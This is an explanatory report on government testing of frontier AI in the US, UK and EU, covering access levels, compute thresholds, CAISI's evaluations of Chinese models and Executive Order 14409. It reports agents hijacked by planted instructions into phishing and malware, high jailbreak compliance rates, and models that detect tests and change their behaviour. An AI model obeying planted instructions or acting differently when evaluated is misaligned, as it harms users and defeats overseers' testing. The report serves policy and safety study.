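# How the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China test frontier AI for dangerous capabilities

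## What governments test for and the choices a testing system must make

Frontier AI testing means checking the most capable general-purpose AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Since 2023, some governments have also run their own tests, some have required developers to test, and some have done both. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have each set up a different system.

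Much of the government testing of frontier AI goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including China, and the EU voiced special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the loss of human control over AI. On the second day, a smaller group, which did not include China, went further. Ten countries, the EU and the heads of the main Western AI companies agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and the governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders carry it out, as the UK government recorded in *Safety Testing* (2023). Nobody at the summit took on a legal duty to test or to submit to tests. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute there (since February 2025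 the AI Security Institute, or AISI), whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026).

### What a test measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in May 2026, though such a list goes out of date within months. The paper also distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system people use, which adds an interface, tools and safety filters. The same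 model may therefore refuse a request in one product and comply with it in another.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software. A capability evaluation measures whether a model has such an ability, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers might have a "helpful-only" version, which the developer never trained to refuse, attack a deliberately vulnerable server and count how often it breaks in. If the public version refused the same task, testers would not know whether the model lacked the skill or the refusal training was hiding it.

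A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. Testers might record how many hours an expert needs to get a forbidden answer out of the finished product. A model can show dangerous capabilities in testing and still have strong safeguards, which may be acceptable if the model is closed. Strong safeguards are much less reassuring for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

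Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 20 of 100 novices produce a workable laboratory plan using only the internet, and 35 of another 100 do so with the model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift studies are slow because they need human participants, but they measure whether the model adds anything to what people can already find, which a model-only test cannot do. Hurel and colleagues list one further type of test, the propensity assessment, in which testers look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage that nobody asked the model to show.

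Timing matters as much as method:

- Pre-deployment evaluation comes before a model reaches outside users. A developer might lend a near-final version to a government institute ten days before launch.
- Post-deployment evaluation comes after. Testers might return to a model when a new trick for evading its filters starts to circulate, or when the developer gives it access to the web.
- Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, for example to write and run code on the company's servers. If that goes on for three months before launch, a rule that applies only at public release misses all three.

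### Catastrophic and societal risks

Governments test for roughly two kinds of risk. Catastrophic risks involve mass harm from a single event or campaign: cyberattacks on essential services, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Societal risks build up across many ordinary conversations. They include manipulation (a chatbot that talks users into purchases or beliefs against their interests), emotional dependence (a user who withdraws from friends in favour of a companion app) and effects on public opinion (millions of people getting the same slanted account of an election).

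Societal and security risks overlap. A model that is good at manipulation, for example, could also persuade an employee to reveal a password, which makes it a cyber risk. The participants in the Bletchley testing session named national security, safety and societal risks together, but the institutes have focused more on the first two. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AISI's subjects as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, and only the last is plainly societal. The reason is probably partly practical, since a laboratory can stage a network intrusion in an afternoon but cannot easily stage a year of nightly conversations with a lonely user. It is also partly political, because a government has to decide which harms it should address before anyone can design a test for them.

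### Four questions

Two governments could run an identical cyber test on an identical model and still have very different systems. The differences show up in the answers to four questions:

1. Who has the mandate?
2. What triggers a test?
3. What access do the testers get?
4. What follows from the result?

A mandate can rest on a statute, an executive order or an agreement that the developer is free to leave, and the body that holds it can be a technical institute, a regulator or an intelligence agency. The consequences of testing range from a private note to the developer, through a published report, to a fine or a refusal to let the product launch. Softer consequences can still be useful. The UK government says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. But a tester that can only advise depends on the developer's willingness to act on its advice. Access and triggers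 need more explanation because both depend on technical details that the laws tend to leave vague.

### What access lets a tester learn

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testers, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level specifies how much testers can see of a model's workings, beyond its answers, and how much background information they receive.

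At AL1, or black-box access, testers send prompts and read the responses. Fuller versions add a helpful-only model, the option to switch off the filters, and the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and often to tell a refusal from a real inability. Testers still can't be highly confident in the results, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and the results depend heavily on their skill at drawing an ability out. The security risk is lower than at deeper levels, but someone with enough queries can train a copycat model on the answers, and a tester could misuse a helpful-only version to assist a real attack.

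AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals. Testers can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they can estimate the chance of a rare harmful answer without waiting for one to appear. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. This gives a better estimate of the upper limit of its abilities, because it can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting does not. But an outsider can also use the token probabilities to work out parts of the model's architecture, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset would help others unlock the same abilities.

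AL3, or white-box access, gives testers full access to the model. They can read and alter the signals passing through the network and change how further training works. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered abilities that prompting had missed. AL3 also carries the greatest security risk, because anyone who steals the weights, the model's trained parameters, has the model. Developers can reduce this risk by letting testers work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or by hosting the testers on site.

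The labels are not yet standardized. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but put raw reasoning traces at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box access. An announcement that a tester had "AL2 access" would therefore leave some doubt about what the tester saw.

The main contribution of the RUSI paper is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. "High" means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. Some of the ratings are shown below, with a dash where the paper identifies no applicable risk.

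| Access given to the tester | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
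| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Write access, the ability to change the model's internals, ranks as the most dangerous overall. A hidden trigger planted in the weights affects every later user, while a clever prompt that evades a safeguard affects only one session. Ordinary queries rank among the least risky types of access but still score "high" for bypassing safeguards. This makes sense because testers who look for ways around the filters end up knowing many of them.

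These ratings are based on expert judgement rather than incident statistics. They draw on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, with support from Google, and the paper describes them as indicative. The paper covers only closed models and private or academic evaluators, so it applies to government testers by analogy. Several of the ratings might be lower for a state laboratory with vetted staff and secure rooms, but such a laboratory would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

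Testers also need enough time with a model, because rerunning a failed test or building one for a particular model takes weeks. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. During a longer test period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour, so no level of access guarantees reliable results on its own.

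### Compute as a trigger

Nobody can test every model at this depth, so a compulsory scheme needs a rule for choosing. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that went into training the model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Running the token through the network takes about two of these operations, and working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four.

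Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. The formula is reasonably accurate for a real model of about this size. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

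A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed actually achieved. With 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that, training the 400-billion-parameter example would take about 64 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because developers regard chip counts as less sensitive than details of architecture and data. The parameter-based formula counts only active parameters, and some models use only a fraction of their network for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

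Compute is at best a rough proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and changes in training have weakened the link further. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to produce each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10% of the compute originally used to train GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the figures, and the idea that o1-high was built from GPT-4o is itself an inference.

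In distillation, a small model trained to imitate a large one inherits much of its ability, but the compute count may cover only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. A model can also gain abilities after training, when someone connects it to a web browser or a code editor, and this adds nothing to the count.

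The argument for keeping the threshold anyway is that it only has to identify the models worth testing. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and auditors can check the figure afterwards. Testers can measure dangerous capabilities only once the model exists. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that relying on those measurements alone would mean expensive evaluations of every new model, including those from start-ups. That seems right, but the threshold has to be updated as models advance if it is to stay useful. Erben and colleagues want it to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

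## The US testing centre and its voluntary agreements with developers

American developers give CAISI their models voluntarily, and no legal threshold determines which models it tests. Most of the Chinese models it has reported on were open-weight, so it could download them without permission. This arrangement has lasted through two presidents and two name changes, but the centre's purpose, leadership and freedom to publish have been much less stable.

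### From safety institute to standards centre

The original AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden. *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that the institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners, and that Biden's order required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. In August 2024, according to MeriTalk, the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary agreements continued after President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, which ended the duty to share data.

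For a few months it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Staff were bracing for cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive, and most of them were probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. The institute survived, partly because members of Congress and much of the tech industry defended it. By March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement with it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

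Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists other tasks, including looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick also wanted the centre to resist foreign regulation of American technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the centre's primary role was largely unchanged, which seems right for its testing work.

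The new mission largely excluded societal risks. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) criticized the centre for moving away from collaboration with academia and civil society, but wrote that its focus began to narrow under Biden. At its first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", which later became "Safety & Security". Oduro had asked, without success, for every group to address bias and discrimination.

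### What the agreements commit a developer to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

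A memorandum of understanding (MOU) sets out what two parties intend to do together, and usually neither can sue the other for failing to do it. For joint research, CAISI uses a more formal agreement between a federal body and an outside partner, called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It has CRADAs with the data and testing company Scale AI and the non-profit OpenMined. NIST also lists an MOU with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation of AI that federal bodies are considering buying.

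The May agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no requirement that developers submit every model, delay a launch until testing ends or fix the problems testers find. A developer could therefore withhold its most worrying model and still be a partner. CAISI has tested some models that remained unreleased, so it can sometimes examine a system that only the developer is using, but only if the developer offers access.

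### How an evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, gives the clearest account of what reduced safeguards can mean. For the capability tests, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The models kept their refusal training, so the scores may understate what they can do.

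CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services, which is roughly the black-box access described earlier. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so in that published work it potentially had deeper access to the Chinese model than to the American ones, though unpublished tests may involve more access. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced some of the scores that GLM-5.2's developer had reported.

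The testers then gave each model tools, a set of tasks and a fixed budget. For example, a model attempting a software exploit could send up to 300 messages. Fixed budgets make comparisons fairer, but a model that fails within 300 messages might succeed with more, so a low score doesn't show that it can't do the task.

Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce formed in November 2024 and convened by CAISI. Their expertise matters because a software tester at NIST may not know whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous or merely sounds convincing. Members include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google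 DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 has since given security agencies a larger part in cyber testing.

The findings are also meant to reach the developer. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to change anything.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

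By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had published at least three under its new name: one of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. These five reports are all about Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison. For example, CAISI reported how well Mythos Preview could write exploits in an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report.

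The September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* were:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
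- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
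- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The jailbreak result is the easiest to interpret because it includes both rates. A ratio alone, such as "twelve times as likely", could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%, which would call for quite different levels of concern.

The presentation was also openly political. Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates", and the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI" for the Chinese models. The department that announced the results of this comparison between American and Chinese products is also responsible for promoting American industry, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

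Another criticism is that results were published too slowly. A former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Users were adopting the model during that time. According to NIST's release, downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

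Some of the findings also soon became outdated, because later Chinese models did not necessarily share the high running costs and poor resistance to hijacking of the particular models CAISI had tested earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, cost less to run than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In July, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

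The V4 Pro evaluation also shows why a government might want tests of its own. DeepSeek's self-reported results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. These are some of the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026):

| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
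| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | Private to CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Restricted | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two restricted tests. Material from public benchmarks may have been included in training, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the gap on the public hacking puzzles was almost as wide. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results.

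To combine the scores, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got the "eight months" figure by finding when American models reached V4 Pro's level. A single score can hide that a model is stronger in some areas than in others, and in the GLM-5.2 report CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level overall with an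 American model from December 2025, but on cyber it was about level with one from February 2026.

The newest published evaluation is of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. CAISI tested it jointly with the UK's AISI and published the results on 23 July, before the model's weights were due on 27 July at the latest. One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

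The other part, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

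### A chemistry benchmark

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 CRADA with CAISI. The government chose the subject, chemistry. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, each of which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize by their wording. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train on them.

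Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the benchmark. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

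Scale's research lead described DualChem's purpose partly in terms of uplift for novices, but the test has no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. The results are more informative about safeguards, and suggest that models can often identify sensitive questions but that this has little influence on whether they answer. Scale also has a commercial interest in such tests, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar ones in any domain the government wanted.

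### The halt in publication and the centre's condition in late 2026

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in a story that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some in the administration were annoyed with Cairncross because they believed the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued testing internally.

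In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations came out in July, so the halt did not cover every Chinese model. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that recent evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both and to publish its findings "as appropriate", which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

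The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

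In its latest change of name, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order in September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order gives the new term the same meaning as the old one in federal law, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The new name does not in itself widen the centre's remit.

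The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and an informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to find out who changed which findings.

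The national-security argument for secrecy has grown stronger as models have improved. If an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, criminals could learn from a detailed public report which system to seek out, and foreign governments could learn what American testers can detect. Evaluators who use classified information about weapons or attack methods could not publish much of their work anyway. Developers might also share less if they expected every weakness to become public before they could fix it.

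The critics reply that these are not only military questions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain their decisions publicly because those decisions affect the public. He argued that letting the executive branch handle model safety in secret pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. As a civilian body, CAISI had been able to share findings with outside researchers, who could check them for mistakes. OpenAI also wants the centre strengthened and has praised its technical ability. The company has an interest in the outcome, since the alternative may be review by security agencies that are more willing to delay a launch.

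CAISI's own reports weaken the argument for a general halt to publishing test results. The GLM-5.2 assessment compares how often models answered sensitive biological questions without printing the questions, and the published PortBench scores don't reveal the tasks. Officials could publish results for American models in the same way, and hold back a result until the developer has fixed any problem it shows. Without even a delayed summary, the public can't tell whether an American model went on sale after a reassuring test, an alarming one or none.

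## Classified cyber testing under US Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second way for the government to test American frontier models, alongside CAISI's agreements. The new tests cover only hacking ability and use a classified benchmark. Participation is voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for every customer. This makes it harder to assume that developers can freely decline testing.

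### What section 3 sets up

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. The testing rules are in section 3, published in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark, and it gives no compute figure.

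Three bodies lead the work:

- the Treasury
- the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and codebreaking agency
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence

They have to consult the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The NSA's director then decides which models count as covered, after consulting a shorter list of officials that leaves out Commerce and NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, the government's main civilian tester, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in that decision.

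The order leaves it slightly unclear how much the NSA director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" right after describing the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets the threshold. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is over the threshold, without naming an official. Critics of the order generally assume that the director decides both where the threshold is and which models are over it. This is probably how it works in practice, since so few people can see the benchmark.

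For a developer that takes part, the process has three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models.

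Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' early access. If the government took 30 days and the partners had two weeks, the public launch would come about six weeks after the handover. Thirty days is a maximum, so a three-day review would be enough.

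The order doesn't specify how deep the government's access should go. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. It also warns that storing these details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

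A bad result has no formal consequence. The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so an agency that can restrict a model on another legal basis can still do so.

### Ninety days, fourteen days or thirty

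The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring, and that an early draft would have made the review compulsory.

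In May the administration was still debating whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should be in charge. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was already testing Mythos by then. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, argued that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. His argument concerned equipping the NSA as well as supervising developers, and these aims can conflict. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, so the NSA may want to use the models it evaluates.

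Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The signed order routes consultation with NIST through the Commerce Secretary, and it shortens the review from up to 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter review a minor win for the industry in what was otherwise practically the same document.

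Thirty days is a reasonable compromise. It is close to the period in the EU's Code of Practice and much longer than the few days outside testers have sometimes had. Fourteen days would have left little time to rerun a failed test. Ninety days would have given testers time to build tasks for a particular model, but it could have cost the developer three months of sales, and rivals outside the scheme could have launched in the meantime.

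### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

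Officials met more than ten companies the next day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes participants still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may have been less final than the announcement suggested. The White House confirmed that only the companies at the meeting would learn the framework's contents.

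In one decision that leaked, officials told the companies that the voluntary tests would leave out open-weight models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters story. People familiar with the meeting said the exemption also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

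There is a practical case for exempting Chinese open-weight models, because Washington cannot expect Moonshot AI to hand over a model a month early, and CAISI can download the weights once they are out. The case is weaker for American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. The exemption probably has more to do with competition. Kimi K3 had come out in July, and officials did not want to slow American developers of open models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

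National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the flexible approach at a security conference in Las Vegas, arguing that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of the process being completed. He has a point about detailed technical rules, since a fixed set of hacking tasks can become too easy within months. But a law could specify who tests, how long testing lasts and what right of appeal applies, and let the testers choose the tasks.

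Five Democratic senators made a similar case on the day of the meeting. They asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American models, and warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" would make Chinese models look more predictable to customers. The American AI Security Act is among the proposals in Congress for compulsory testing.

Later in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told an intelligence conference that "we want access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

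### Who checks the NSA's judgement

Mingyan Liu made the main institutional objection in October, arguing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. If the benchmark tested attacks on office networks thoroughly but barely covered industrial control systems, a model that was good at attacking power stations could fall below the threshold, and few people outside the agencies would know enough to object. A badly chosen threshold could also delay a harmless model.

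Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's process for authorizing cloud services.

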